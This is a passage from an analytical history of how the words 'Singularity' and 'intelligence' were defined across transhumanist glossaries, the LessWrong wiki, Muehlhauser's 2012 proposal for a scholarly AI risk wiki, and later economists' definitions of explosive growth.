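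Two of Yudkowsky's entries gave more than one meaning. He wrote that venture capitalists used "nanotechnology" for any technology on the scale of billionths of a metre, while transhumanists meant building large objects to exact molecular specifications. "Singularitarian" had first meant someone who believed in the concept of a Singularity, but had come to mean someone who tried to bring one about. He credited Mark Plus with the first meaning, in 1991, and himself with the second, in 2000, so he was reporting a change that he had made and was still promoting. But in both entries he explained who used the word in which way, and More's entry for "Singularity" would have been better if it had included the same information.

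Yudkowsky also asked whether there was a reason "why ExI [the Extropy Institute] can't borrow Anders Sandberg's glossary". It was a good question, because much of More's list overlapped with Sandberg's glossary. All five of More's entries under D appeared word for word in Sandberg's, along with thirteen others that Sandberg had added. Sandberg had probably copied the five, since More's list was older.

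The institute had some reason to keep its own list, which partly recorded words from its magazine. But More also wanted a general reference for the institute's website, and Sandberg's lexicon was already much closer to being one. By the end of 2001 a newcomer could consult More's list, Sandberg's lexicon, Yudkowsky's glossaries, Bostrom's FAQ or the older Extropians' FAQ. These sources did not agree. The Extropians' FAQ defined the Singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, after which it slows down, whereas More's list did not mention a slowdown.

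Copying could also make it look as if several people had reached the same definition independently. Nanotechnology Now credits Sandberg with a definition of "Singularity" that matches the one in More's list except that it spells out "nanotechnology". Someone who found both might think two experts agreed, when one had probably copied the other or both had copied a third person. If the institute had borrowed Sandberg's glossary openly, readers would at least have known there was only one source, and they would have had only one page to correct.

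### The wikis of SL4 and LessWrong

A wiki lets many people maintain the same page, so it could in principle have solved the problem of duplicate glossaries. SL4 had one by late 2004, when its website sent readers there for details of scheduled online chats. The site also warned that a helpful person in the chat room might be a stranger who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish". Members clearly knew the word needed explaining, but a page about chat times doesn't show that they used the wiki to define it.

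The LessWrong wiki began as a glossary. Its creator, ciphergoth (2009), explained its purpose in *What isn't the wiki for?* less than 15 hours after it opened. By then it had more than 20 articles by five people. He said he could not send friends to LessWrong because the discussions assumed that everyone had been reading Overcoming Bias for years. He wanted the wiki to give newcomers "a fighting chance" of understanding what the regulars were talking about. He complained that outsiders could not follow the vocabulary, but did not say that the regulars misunderstood one another.

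To avoid duplication, he also wanted people to write an article on Wikipedia if it could go there, and he made a template that linked each wiki page to the Wikipedia article of the same name. The page on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a being that can predict your choices, therefore only had to explain local vocabulary, such as "Omega" for the predictor, and link to relevant blog posts. He did not want people to use the wiki to debate or advance their own ideas, because LessWrong itself was better for both.

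Anna Salamon agreed that the wiki should help newcomers and summarise what the community had worked out, but she also wanted a list of open problems. Ciphergoth asked how the editors would agree on what belonged in such a list, and suggested that she keep it among her personal pages. Salamon then asked whether he was giving an opinion as a contributor or making a decision as the wiki's administrator. She tried to hold a poll, but votes seemed to disappear and nobody trusted the result. Ciphergoth remained unconvinced but let the others go ahead.

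A commenter proposed handling disagreements the way Wikipedia does, by describing the range of opinions instead of choosing one. Another user, badger, suggested adding a wiki entry for any word that someone with a background in mathematics, psychology, economics or philosophy would not recognise. That rule works well for invented terms such as "optimization power", but less well for "intelligence", because a psychologist would recognise the word and might not notice that LessWrong users meant something other than the ability behind test scores.

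The entry for "Singularity" in LessWrong's older wiki begins with a note that the term has "a number of different meanings", then describes Yudkowsky's three schools. The later version on LessWrong adds that the site mostly uses the term for the intelligence explosion. This is sensible, because outsiders learn both what to assume on the site and that other people may mean something else. However, the entry is less neutral than it looks. All three categories come from Yudkowsky, who belonged to one of the schools, and the entry omits the inflection point, which he had left off his list.

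Users could edit the entry and undo each other's changes. According to LessWrong's revision history, someone reversed an edit about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about the dangers of future technology, because Joy was "not considered especially insightful in these parts". Another edit removed copies of a link because Yudkowsky had recently deleted it. These edits were minor, but they suggest that the community's opinions, especially Yudkowsky's, affected what stayed on the page.

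### A jointly written paper

In November 2009, Kaj Sotala (2009) proposed a more ambitious use of the wiki in *a less wrong singularity article*, suggesting that LessWrong users write up Yudkowsky's arguments as a paper. Hanson and others had complained that the arguments were spread over so many blog posts that outsiders could not evaluate them, and Yudkowsky did not seem to think writing them up was worth his time. The journal *Minds and Machines* was planning a special issue that would include AI, and wanted papers of 4,000 to 12,000 words by January. Sotala set up a wiki page for the draft and said anyone could edit it.

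While reviewing models of the Singularity for a paper, one commenter had struggled to find anything to cite for ideas that insiders treated as "folklore". If the paper mentioned such an idea without a source, outsiders might credit the wrong person and insiders might suspect theft. An earlier published paper describing the idea would have solved this problem, but an anonymous wiki page could not.

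Others doubted that the plan would work. One thought that letting anyone edit the page would kill the project, because everybody would wait for somebody else to do the work. Another pointed out that a critic might take the trouble to answer the paper and then be told that it did not contain the best arguments, so the paper would need the support of people critics already took seriously. A definition needs similar support, because people gain little by attacking or adopting one that its supposed users feel free to ignore.

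The prediction about editing was right. The draft on the wiki, LessWrong's *Singularity paper*, has an abstract, two short sections and a list of sources that includes twelve of Yudkowsky's posts. The section on the intended main subject, whether an AI would improve itself explosively, has only three lines of notes, and the "Conclusions" section is empty.

The abstract refers to an "intelligence explosion" and never uses the word "Singularity". Its wording on "intelligence" is more tentative: researchers might build AI once they understood intelligence or "whatever similar concept" explains human technological success. This honestly admits that "intelligence" might be the wrong word, but a critic still couldn't tell what the AI is supposed to be improving. In the comments on Sotala's post, a sceptic said the argument would be more convincing if somebody showed that intelligence or power could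 be counted the way physicists count neutrons in a reactor.

### Muehlhauser's draft FAQ

In *FAI FAQ draft*, Muehlhauser (2011) asked LessWrong readers to comment on his answer to "What is the Singularity?", part of a planned FAQ on Friendly AI. Readers could suggest changes, but as the author he decided whether to make them. He said that people might mean many things by the word, cited Sandberg's longer list, and explained Yudkowsky's three schools. He put the intelligence explosion first and gave it the most space, but did not call it the correct meaning.

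Readers soon found problems with the draft, which said that a machine might improve its own intelligence "faster and better than humans can". One commenter asked whether this meant better than humans could improve human intelligence, or better than they could improve the machine's. These are different claims, because a machine might easily beat people at redesigning brains and still be worse than a team of engineers at redesigning itself. Another reader thought the comparison was misleading, since people had been using computers to design computers for decades. On that view, machines would gradually take over more of the work rather than suddenly overtake unaided humans.

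The longest dispute about a source concerned Vinge's 1993 essay. Muehlhauser wrote that the essay called the arrival of superintelligence an "event horizon" and compared it to a black hole's. One reader objected that physicists' theories fail at or near the singularity, not at the event horizon. Another said that the essay did not mention event horizons or black holes. This reader found that Wikipedia credited Vinge with a black hole comparison but cited a Singularity Institute page that gave no source.

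In his 1983 *Omni* column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge used the centre of a black hole as his metaphor, not its horizon. Muehlhauser had probably assumed that "event horizon", Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's school, was Vinge's own phrase. If nobody had checked, the FAQ would have become another source people could cite for the mistake.

Readers also disagreed about what belonged in a definition. One wanted the FAQ to mention objections, such as that progress sometimes slows down for centuries. Another replied that an answer meant only to explain a term shouldn't include counterarguments. But Muehlhauser's answer also gave reasons to think that an intelligence explosion might happen. It listed the achievements of computers, from proving theorems to winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, before explaining what an intelligence explosion was. Another commenter thought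 the FAQ should at least answer the obvious worry that each improvement might be harder than the last.

### One event, four entries

Suppose people build a mind far more intelligent than any human. Nobody can predict what it will do, but it never improves itself, and technology keeps advancing at its usual pace. Whether this counts as a Singularity depends on which entry a reader looks up.

| Entry | Does it give more than one sense? | Is this a Singularity? |
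|---|---|---|
| More's list | No | No, because development has not accelerated. |
| Transhuman Page | Yes, two | No, because change is not unimaginably fast, and this is not the moment when progress is fastest. |
| LessWrong's wiki | Yes, three, with one preferred | Yes as an event horizon, but not as an intelligence explosion, which is the sense the site prefers. |
| Muehlhauser's draft | Yes, three | Yes as an event horizon, but not as an intelligence explosion. |

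More's entry gives the clearest answer, but a reader who relied on it would misunderstand Vinge, whom it credits. Sandberg's page says the word is ambiguous, but neither sense it gives covers this case. The two later entries do cover it, and a reader of either would know to ask which sense someone meant. None of the four defines "intelligence", so two people could agree that they were discussing an intelligence explosion but disagree about what would be increasing.

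## What was the scholarly AI risk wiki of 2012 meant to do?

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, suggested a reference work much bigger than any of the earlier glossaries. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he asked LessWrong readers for feedback on a site with more than a hundred linked articles, to be written over two years, mostly by paid researchers. The institute was still weighing the costs and benefits of building it. He also wanted to give donors an example of what their money could buy.

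### The plan

Muehlhauser proposed a wiki modeled on Scholarpedia, an online encyclopedia written by scholars. The articles would be free to read and about as difficult as those in *Scientific American*. The site would run on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, but only carefully selected authors could create or edit pages, and experts in each subject would curate them. At first the editors would be the institute's researchers. Most of the authors would be its staff, research associates or part-time "remote researchers".

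Authors would keep revising their articles as experts commented on them, without formal peer review. Muehlhauser expected many of these experts to come from LessWrong, the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and others already working on existential risk. This process would be faster than journal review, but many of the people checking an article would share its author's assumptions and vocabulary, so they might not notice a term that would confuse outsiders.

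He listed 111 example articles, including biographies of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, puzzles in decision theory, "Moore's Law" and "Regulation and AI Risk". "The Singularity" would have its own page, as would each of Yudkowsky's three schools, under the titles "Intelligence Explosion", "Event Horizon Thesis" and "Acceleration Thesis". "Intelligence" would be separate from "Optimization Power" and from "Universal Intelligence", the name of Legg and Hutter's measure.

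Giving each sense its own page was a good idea, because people writing about the Singularity could link to the sense they were using or criticizing. The word "thesis" also helps, because people can reject the acceleration thesis without arguing about what "Singularity" should mean. But the list had no page for the inflection point, the moment when progress is fastest, which LessWrong's wiki also left out. We also can't tell from the titles alone which meaning of "intelligence" the other pages would have used.

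The site would have been much more than a glossary. Muehlhauser said that most of the articles would contain research that nobody had published, even in a blog comment. This research existed only in the heads and private documents of people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

### Why linked pages?

Muehlhauser thought David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the Singularity showed the limits of an ordinary article. A journal paper could be clear and scholarly, but even at 65 pages it could cover only a tiny fraction of the evidence and answer only a tiny fraction of the objections that seem obvious to one reader or another.

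Readers also have different objections. One might accept that minds are physical, that AI could arrive soon and that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but think that engineers could lock it in a "box" with no access to the outside world. This reader could go straight to the pages on why boxing might fail. A second might doubt that AI was coming soon, and would start with the forecasts. A third might agree that machines could replace us but see no reason to prefer human values to a machine's, and would find an article on that.

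Suppose there are only four such questions, and each reader either accepts or doubts the institute's answer to each one, which makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of reader. To address each kind's exact doubts, an author would have to write 16 articles, or one long article that most people would have to skip much of. Four linked pages would be enough, because each reader could open only the ones they need. With ten questions, there would be 1,024 kinds of reader but still only ten pages.

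This works only if the pages use words in the same way. A reader who jumps between pages may miss the definition of "intelligence" that a linear article would give before the arguments that depend on it. The page on forecasts might use "human-level intelligence" to describe a machine that does most mental tasks as well as a person, while the page on goals might use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving any goal. A reader could accept both pages and combine them into an argument that neither author had made. Linked pages therefore need consistent terms even more than a long article does, though Muehlhauser did not mention this.

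He did mention some practical advantages. Authors could paraphrase parts of existing papers and later combine a few wiki articles into a journal article. Every finished page would be useful even if the institute never completed the rest, whereas a half-finished journal paper is of little use.

### Did anyone want it to fix the words?

Muehlhauser listed three main benefits. The wiki would make a clearer argument for caring about AI risk, give people a clearer picture of the situation, and make research easier.

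For the first, he quoted two people who had found the existing arguments hard to follow. Nick Beckstead thought most presentations of the institute's views were unclear, incomplete, too long and not credible enough. Chris Hallquist had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, but even after guessing how to fill the gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments, he "still ended up with very little".

Second, Muehlhauser thought the wiki would make it much easier to get the best available picture of AI risk, and would clarify that picture even for the experts. By his account, someone who wanted it in 2012 had to read several books, hundreds of articles and posts, and the archives of several forums and a mailing list, then work out the missing steps and talk to the leading experts for dozens of hours.

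Researchers had the same trouble, and they also had to work out what to cite. In an established field, an author can reuse the sources that earlier authors found, but a newcomer to AI risk had to find every source alone. The wiki would have a built-in reference system.

None of these benefits is stable terminology. Better definitions may make an argument clearer, but so may filling in a missing step or citing evidence. Hallquist complained about gaps, which would have remained even if everyone had agreed on what every word meant. Nobody in the comments on *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* suggested that the site would end disputes about meaning. The only objection to a term came from Wei Dai, who disliked the phrase "AI risk" but called that "a different issue".

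Muehlhauser came closer to the idea a month later, in an exchange about whether the institute should publish academic papers. He complained that people could interpret every other paragraph of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in five different ways and had no references to check. He also said that blog posts were often too disorganised and ambiguous to save the staff from long conversations with interested people, and that a scholarly wiki would probably do better than papers at preventing such conversations. He wanted less ambiguity, but he did not say that shared definitions were the remedy, and a paragraph can be ambiguous even when its terms are clear. The evidence that anyone proposed or supported the wiki to fix the vocabulary is therefore weak, though fixing the vocabulary is a reasonable later interpretation of what the site might have achieved.

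### The expert who replied about Kurzweil

One of Muehlhauser's stories does seem to involve a mistaken meaning. When a commenter asked whether the wiki could help recruit Friendly AI researchers, Muehlhauser described what happens to an "ubermath", his word for an exceptionally talented mathematician. In his account, such a person might read for a dozen hours or more and become quite interested, but usually does nothing further. Some ask an AI expert for an opinion, and the expert "sends them back a critique of Kurzweil". Muehlhauser added that this had really happened.

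Kurzweil made his predictions by extending curves of technological progress, while the institute worried mainly about machines that improve themselves. In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon explained that people associated the word "singularity" with several claims that the two of them would not defend. Their argument did not depend on any of Kurzweil's curves, and it did not assume that trends would be exponential rather than S-shaped, that hardware determined the pace of software, or that a faster computer necessarily meant faster "thought".

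The expert had probably heard "Singularity", or something like it, and thought of accelerating change. But Muehlhauser told the story in one sentence and didn't say who the expert was, what the mathematician had asked or what the critique said. Kurzweil also predicted machines far more intelligent than people, so some criticisms of him would also apply to the institute. The story is evidence that the institute could lose a potential recruit because of the confusion, but it doesn't show that this happened often.

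The expert would have had no reason to look at the wiki, but the mathematician could have compared the critique with its pages on the acceleration thesis and the intelligence explosion, and noticed that the critique was about the wrong one. Authors could also have saved space by linking to the wiki. Without it, Muehlhauser and Salamon had to begin by listing what they were not claiming, and the next author who used the word would have to do the same.

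Muehlhauser's own point was that talented people gave up before they reached anyone who could explain the unwritten parts of the argument. Those who did make contact, such as a mathematician, would often say that parts of the argument made no sense. The staff would agree, and explain that the mathematician had not seen four of the "55 pieces that have never been written up". These conversations worked, he said, but took a lot of staff time.

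He did not expect the wiki to persuade everyone. A single article rarely made anyone care about AI risk, and academics usually engaged with it only if they already accepted the main premises or knew somebody who did. He thought articles were most useful to people with open minds and to people who accepted the premises but had not noticed what followed from them, and less useful to people with strong intuitions such as "more intelligence implies more benevolence". That intuition partly depends on using "intelligence" as a word of praise, so some of the readers who most needed the wiki's definitions might have benefited least from it.

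### The price

Muehlhauser gave rough costs for a site with all the example articles:

| Item | How he calculated it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | 1,920 hours | $48,000 |
| Remote researchers and writers | $16,000 a month for 24 months | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | A single estimate | $30,000 |
| Total | | $462,000 |

The average article would therefore cost about $4,200 and take about 17 hours of staff time. Writers would receive 83% of the money, since the hard part was putting a few people's unpublished ideas into clear prose.

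The post explained the 1,920 hours as 80 hours a week for 24 months. A commenter pointed out that this should have been 80 hours a month, since 80 × 24 = 1,920. Eighty hours a week for two years would be about 8,300 hours, or more than $200,000 at the same $25 an hour. The mistake was only in the explanation and didn't affect the total.

Another reader thought $30,000 was far too much for a fairly simple website. Even if hosting and technical maintenance cost $500 a month, two years would cost only $12,000, leaving $18,000 to pay for 720 hours of staff time, although good wiki software was free. Somebody replied that a website for a computer-gaming group with more than a hundred members often needs three or four administrators, each working at least five hours a week. That is a fair warning about running a community, but it doesn't explain the design budget. The person who removed spam from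 LessWrong's wiki said that task alone took 5 to 15 minutes a day. Spam would have been less of a problem on Muehlhauser's site, because strangers could not edit it.

A more basic objection was that the price meant little on its own. One reader argued that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive, so donors needed to know whether this was the best use. Muehlhauser agreed and promised to describe some alternatives. The proposal was already part of his series "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction".

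### Write down the new ideas first

Wei Dai wanted the institute to spend the money on other things. He thought its researchers should write down their unpublished ideas as briefly and completely as possible, in blog posts or papers. They could gradually improve LessWrong's existing wiki by adding missing topics and linking to what people had already written. They should also try to make AI risk a proper academic subject, perhaps by holding a conference.

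Wei Dai was also worried about Muehlhauser's habits. In earlier series of posts on ethics and on AI strategy, Muehlhauser had carefully written up the basics to prepare for "the good stuff", but the series had petered out before reaching it. Wei Dai did not want the whole institute to repeat this on a larger scale.

Muehlhauser answered that all three suggestions were under way. Shulman was writing up some of his ideas on a blog, and the remote researchers would work on LessWrong's wiki. Muehlhauser was writing a survey of proposed responses to AI risk with Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence, would be paired with a new conference on the technology's impacts.

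This did not answer the complaint about priorities. The wiki would have included plenty of new research, but also pages on game theory, probability theory and machine learning, which other reference works already covered. If the money had run out after the authors finished the basics, Wei Dai's fear would have come true. But his plan would have done little for newcomers, who would have found more new ideas in a vocabulary they still didn't understand.

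One of the wiki's supporters tried to work out a version of Wei Dai's plan, in which researchers would first publish their ideas as rough blog posts and tidy them up later, but he liked it less once he had written it out. He thought people would judge the institute by the rough posts despite any disclaimer, and somebody would have to convert everything twice, from post to wiki and from wiki to paper. He preferred to start the wiki at once but write the new material first, covering old topics with little more than links.

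### Would it end up abandoned?

Several readers expected the site to fail. One remarked that the internet was "littered with abandoned wikis" and asked why anyone would spend an hour revising an article once the initial enthusiasm faded. Muehlhauser intended to pay people because he had "no hope" of building the wiki with volunteers alone.

A would-be volunteer objected that many people would gladly give their time. Muehlhauser said that he already had six to eight fairly productive volunteers, but that an excited email offering help gave him "almost no information" about whether the sender would do anything. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if 20% of those who wrote in did some work, compared with perhaps one in a hundred million of everyone else, an email provided more than 20 bits of information. (On those figures, someone who wrote in would be 20 million times as likely to help,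 which is about 24 bits.) Muehlhauser said the true figure was much less than 20%.

Muehlhauser and the commenter were using "information" differently, as the commenter suspected. The commenter measured how much an email raised the chance that someone would help. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether that chance was now high enough to rely on. Even at 20%, four out of five volunteers would do nothing.

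Stuart Armstrong had run a similar private wiki for FHI, which he said "hasn't been a great success". He thought a public one would be embarrassing without people who knew how to run a wiki, keep others involved and keep the pages up to date. He doubted that enough people would have the time once the initial interest faded.

Muehlhauser had seen Armstrong's wiki and blamed its failure on the lack of a budget. When someone asked whether he was confident that money would produce lasting activity, he replied, "Not 100%, obviously." Another reader warned against drawing too much from one failed wiki. That warning is fair, since a private wiki for a handful of colleagues differs in many ways from a public site with paid authors. But the plan depended on authors continuing to revise their articles, and Muehlhauser did not say who would pay them after the two years covered by the budget.

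In the same discussion, someone suggested a smaller alternative to a new site, which was to have at most a dozen well-maintained pages on LessWrong's wiki. These would cover the core arguments and counterarguments and link to more advanced work. At Muehlhauser's average cost per article, a dozen would have cost about $50,000. Muehlhauser replied to the suggestion, "You might be right," and said that three people were already adding the topics on his list to LessWrong's wiki.

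Paying people also makes up for a lack of other rewards. *multiuser wiki*, a later discussion of wikis that considers one for the relaunched LessWrong, argues that people contribute to wikis largely for personal reasons, and that writing an anonymous consensus account of an idea "is not too rewarding". A blogger may become known for inventing a term, but someone who spends a weekend making thirty pages use the term consistently gets no such credit, even though that work might help readers more.

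### A book instead of a wiki

The supporter who had examined Wei Dai's plan thought the institute needed to make its case in a single document that was kept up to date, and that academic papers were bad at this. If a researcher argued something sloppily in one paper and improved the argument in another, readers had to find and read both, and might not see why the second mattered without the first. Authors also had to keep finding new ways to introduce the same ideas.

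Yudkowsky explained the Singularity differently in 2000 and in 2007, so a reader could quote either text as his view. A wiki page that he kept up to date would show his current definition and keep the old one in its revision history.

This document could instead be a book. It could be written in LaTeX (a system for typesetting academic papers) and stored with revision-control software, which tracks every change to a file. A book has a fixed reading order, so newcomers could start at the beginning, and he could put it on his friends' e-readers. Its chapters would be easier to turn into papers, and outsiders could suggest exact changes without permission to edit the original.

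He admitted that wikis were easier to use and more familiar, and that much of the planned content consisted of asides about other people's work that would end up in an appendix. Someone else added that search engines index wikis and that people can link to a particular page.

Books and wikis each have an advantage for settling what a word means. In a book, the author can define "intelligence" in chapter 1 and expect readers of chapter 5 to have seen it. But someone arguing on a forum can't expect an opponent to read chapter 1, and will find it much easier to link to a wiki page. In arguing for the wiki, Muehlhauser also assumed that readers should be able to start in different places. A wiki would have suited people who arrived with an objection better than a book, which would have suited friends who had agreed to learn the subject.

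### Who would have the final say?

The cheapest choice was to use LessWrong's wiki, which already existed and had relevant articles and some volunteers. The supporter of the book thought the institute would soon be unhappy there, because it would want the final say over how its case was presented, a site containing only text it had approved, and its own name at the top. LessWrong users might also not want the institute to treat their wiki as its property.

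He worried about edit wars, in which people keep undoing each other's changes. In his example, someone wanted to add a criticism to the page about Yudkowsky, and the institute considered it silly. The institute could remove it from its own site and tell the critic to try Wikipedia, but people might then read too much into the removal.

Another commenter wanted to keep the two apart for the sake of good relations, arguing that LessWrong users could casually dismiss the AI researcher Pei Wang, but the institute's staff had to treat him with respect and disagree through academic publications. This commenter even thought Muehlhauser had been wrong to post his conversation with Wang on LessWrong. Someone else agreed about the separation but saw nothing wrong with the post.

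These worries also apply to definitions, though nobody made the connection. Wang, for example, did not define intelligence the way Muehlhauser and Salamon did. If the institute's researchers edited the page on "Intelligence", they could keep its wording stable by approving every change, but Wang could still use his own definition and would have had some reason to see the page as the institute's opinion. An open page could include his view more easily, but somebody could rewrite it the next day. The best arrangement would probably have been a closed page that listed several senses and named who used each. Muehlhauser's plan allowed for this, since it included outside experts, but he described no rule for handling disagreements.

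He said he was not assuming the analysis would support the institute's "very specific positions", though he was pretty sure it would recommend considerable concern about AI risk. One reader suggested adding a question-and-answer site, partly because visitors to the wiki would wonder where the people who disagreed were.

One such person had already commented that he saw no point in an exhaustive list of ways AI could fail before anybody had built an AI. He compared it to Bronze Age people planning defences against self-replicating nanotechnology. He hoped to program an AI, and wanted each article on a failure to include code that would produce it, so that he could avoid writing that code himself. Another reader answered that people who agree that something is a problem must "sometimes be allowed to have the second discussion", about what to do, without returning every time to whether the problem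 exists. A reference page can help because people can send a newcomer to it and carry on, but it can also make it easier to ignore a newcomer who has a good objection.

The book's supporter ended by proposing, as a compromise, that the institute put its unpublished work straight into LessWrong's wiki and copy the pages to its own site once they were complete enough.

### What happened instead

The institute carried out the first half of this. In November 2012 the post *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* announced that the institute had "massively improved" LessWrong's wiki by creating or greatly expanding articles. The project's manager credited Wei Dai with the suggestion and thanked eleven people, including Armstrong, for their work. But the post described the improvements as preparation for "a more ambitious scholarly AI risk wiki", so the institute had not yet given up on the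 separate site.

The manager had cared more about content than presentation, and hoped that LessWrong users would fix the remaining grammar and style problems. One reader immediately asked whether anyone was checking that edits to the prose didn't make the pages less accurate. Definitions are particularly vulnerable to this, because an editor who replaces "intelligence explosion" with "Singularity" to avoid repeating a phrase changes the meaning of the sentence.

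A commenter listed twelve more articles that he wanted others to write or expand, including one on the doomsday argument, which Sandberg's lexicon had explained by 2000. Volunteers eventually wrote eight of them, but one user, AlexMennen, wrote seven of those. This bore out both Muehlhauser's claim that a few volunteers could be very productive and the sceptics' claim that a wiki might depend on very few people.

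The institute's priorities changed within weeks. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a major transition away from twelve years of movement-building. MIRI (2013), as the institute was now called, then explained that it would put less effort that year into reaching the public, and most of its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The strategy also covered "expository research", which meant explaining and organising ideas that people could otherwise get only from conversations with experts or from disorganised sources such as mailing list archives. The wiki was largely meant to do this. MIRI said its expository work had been very useful, mainly because thousands of people read it on the institute's website, but decided not to invest much in it in 2013. It doubted the value of producing more when several papers already existed, Sotala and Yampolskiy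 were finishing their survey, and Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence.

The strategy did not mention the wiki, but this decision probably ended the plan, since nearly all of the $462,000 was for the kind of work that MIRI had decided to stop buying. One of MIRI's reasons was the survey, which helped make the wiki seem unnecessary. Muehlhauser had mentioned the survey to Wei Dai in 2012 as something the institute was doing anyway.

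A survey and a book could replace the wiki as explanations of AI risk, but they were less suitable for looking up a term in the middle of an argument. The original problem also remained. The same strategy document said that few people could do useful research on AI strategy, and that newcomers struggled to catch up because experts had not clearly written up most of their analysis.

MIRI thought academics often ignored work on AI strategy because it depended on several assumptions they might reject, including the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal. In 2012 Muehlhauser had wanted to give each assumption its own page. By 2013 MIRI preferred problems that people could work on without accepting any of the assumptions. A mathematician could understand a precisely stated problem quickly and enjoy it without worrying about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of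 the highest honours in mathematics), read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Such problems also avoid disputes about words, because mathematicians don't need to know what "Singularity" means to work on them, but they don't help people who want to know whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

The institute still did some work to explain its ideas. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers that the institute published itself, including Yudkowsky's on the intelligence explosion and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy. The staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and more than 15 on Hanson's forthcoming book about computer copies of human brains. Those hours were a small fraction of the 1,920 that Muehlhauser had planned for the wiki.

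The institute never built the separate site. Years later, a reader of the original proposal wrote that research on AI risk was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate, and that LessWrong's wiki seemed dead. He was thinking of reviving the project himself and asked why nobody had done it, but no one in the thread answered.

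## Did shared reference pages settle what the words mean?

In January 2013, around the time it set aside its plan for a scholarly wiki, the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Staff and supporters liked the old name, but after some market research the institute chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI). Researchers had warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models, and thought a name that revealed little was "a feature, not a bug".

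One follower welcomed the name change, saying that "Singularity" no longer meant much, but the institute did not give this reason. The new name kept the other disputed word, "intelligence". MIRI still wanted to make sure that "smarter-than-human intelligence" would benefit society, but people had not yet agreed on a scale for "smarter".

### Who still says "Singularity"?

According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles about the dangers of AI, people have used "singularity" inconsistently, and the word is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. The writers give no count, so the claim about declining use is an informed impression, and it covers only that community.

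People who build AI still use the word "Singularity". In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that people were already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun, and then forecast what AI would do in 2026 and 2027. If the event horizon is meant in the strong sense, nobody past it could make such forecasts, so Altman must have meant something looser.

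Economists also kept the word "singularity". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 28 publications, and in several of them "singularity" is a claim about economic growth. "Explosive growth" is a newer term for much the same thing. The table shows how six of these definitions, taken literally, apply to two imaginary cases. In the first, world output grows by 35% every year. In the second, it falls from 100 to 60 in a slump and then recovers to 81 in one year, also a 35% rise.

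| Definition | Steady growth of 35% | Slump and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2008), "singularity": a sharp break from past trends, with the economy soon doubling every week to month | No | No |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), "singularities": unbounded machine intelligence or growth in a finite time | No | No |
| Nordhaus (2021), "Singularity": growth passes 20% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson (2021), "explosive growth": output grows by more than 30% in a year | Yes | Yes |
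| Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), "explosive growth": output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level | Yes | No |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026), "explosive growth": growth is faster than exponential | No | No |

The list includes two definitions by Tom Davidson, and steady growth of 35% counts as an explosion under only one of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition resembles his first, but excludes recoveries. Aghion, Jones and Jones also distinguished growth whose rate rises without limit but is finite on every date from growth that reaches infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential growth would be the first kind, and hyperbolic growth the second.

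The economists disagree as much as the transhumanists did, but their disagreements are easier to spot. A reader who sees "20 percent per year" in one paper and "30%" in another can tell at once that the definitions differ. None of the numerical thresholds involves minds. Growth could pass Nordhaus's threshold without any machine smarter than a person, or stay at 3% for years after a machine smarter than any person existed.

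The feedback-loop sense has also survived. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of computers improve their own algorithms, so the same computers can run more of them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called almost the same process a "software intelligence explosion". Epoch AI, a research group, published both articles in the same series.

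### What did the later reference pages do with rival meanings?

AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* has about 70 entries, nearly all with a single meaning. It notes that people use "human-level AI" ambiguously and refers readers to a longer page. It has no entry for "Singularity" or for "intelligence" on its own, the two words that caused the most trouble. More than 30 entries cite a page of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

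That dependence changed the meaning of at least one term. Yudkowsky had used "optimization power" to measure how far an agent gets the outcomes it prefers. The AI Impacts glossary defines it as the strength of a process's ability to improve systems, which is close to how Bostrom used it in his book. A chess program that beats a grandmaster has a lot of optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense but may have none in the glossary's, because winning a game doesn't improve any system. Anyone who used the glossary to read the 2008 debate would misunderstand Yudkowsky, and the entry does not mention another sense.

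"Takeoff" has a similar problem. AI Impacts gives decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose output doubles between 2030 and 2034, doubles again during 2035, and superintelligence emerges over the same six years. Christiano would call this slow and AI Impacts would call it moderate. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which most people would not call slow.

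AISafety.info deals with this better, mainly because its article explains which claims do not follow from which. A hard takeoff doesn't require an AI to improve itself, and self-improvement might begin gradually. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement begins. These distinctions are useful to newcomers, who might otherwise assume that everyone who expects an explosion expects it to be sudden.

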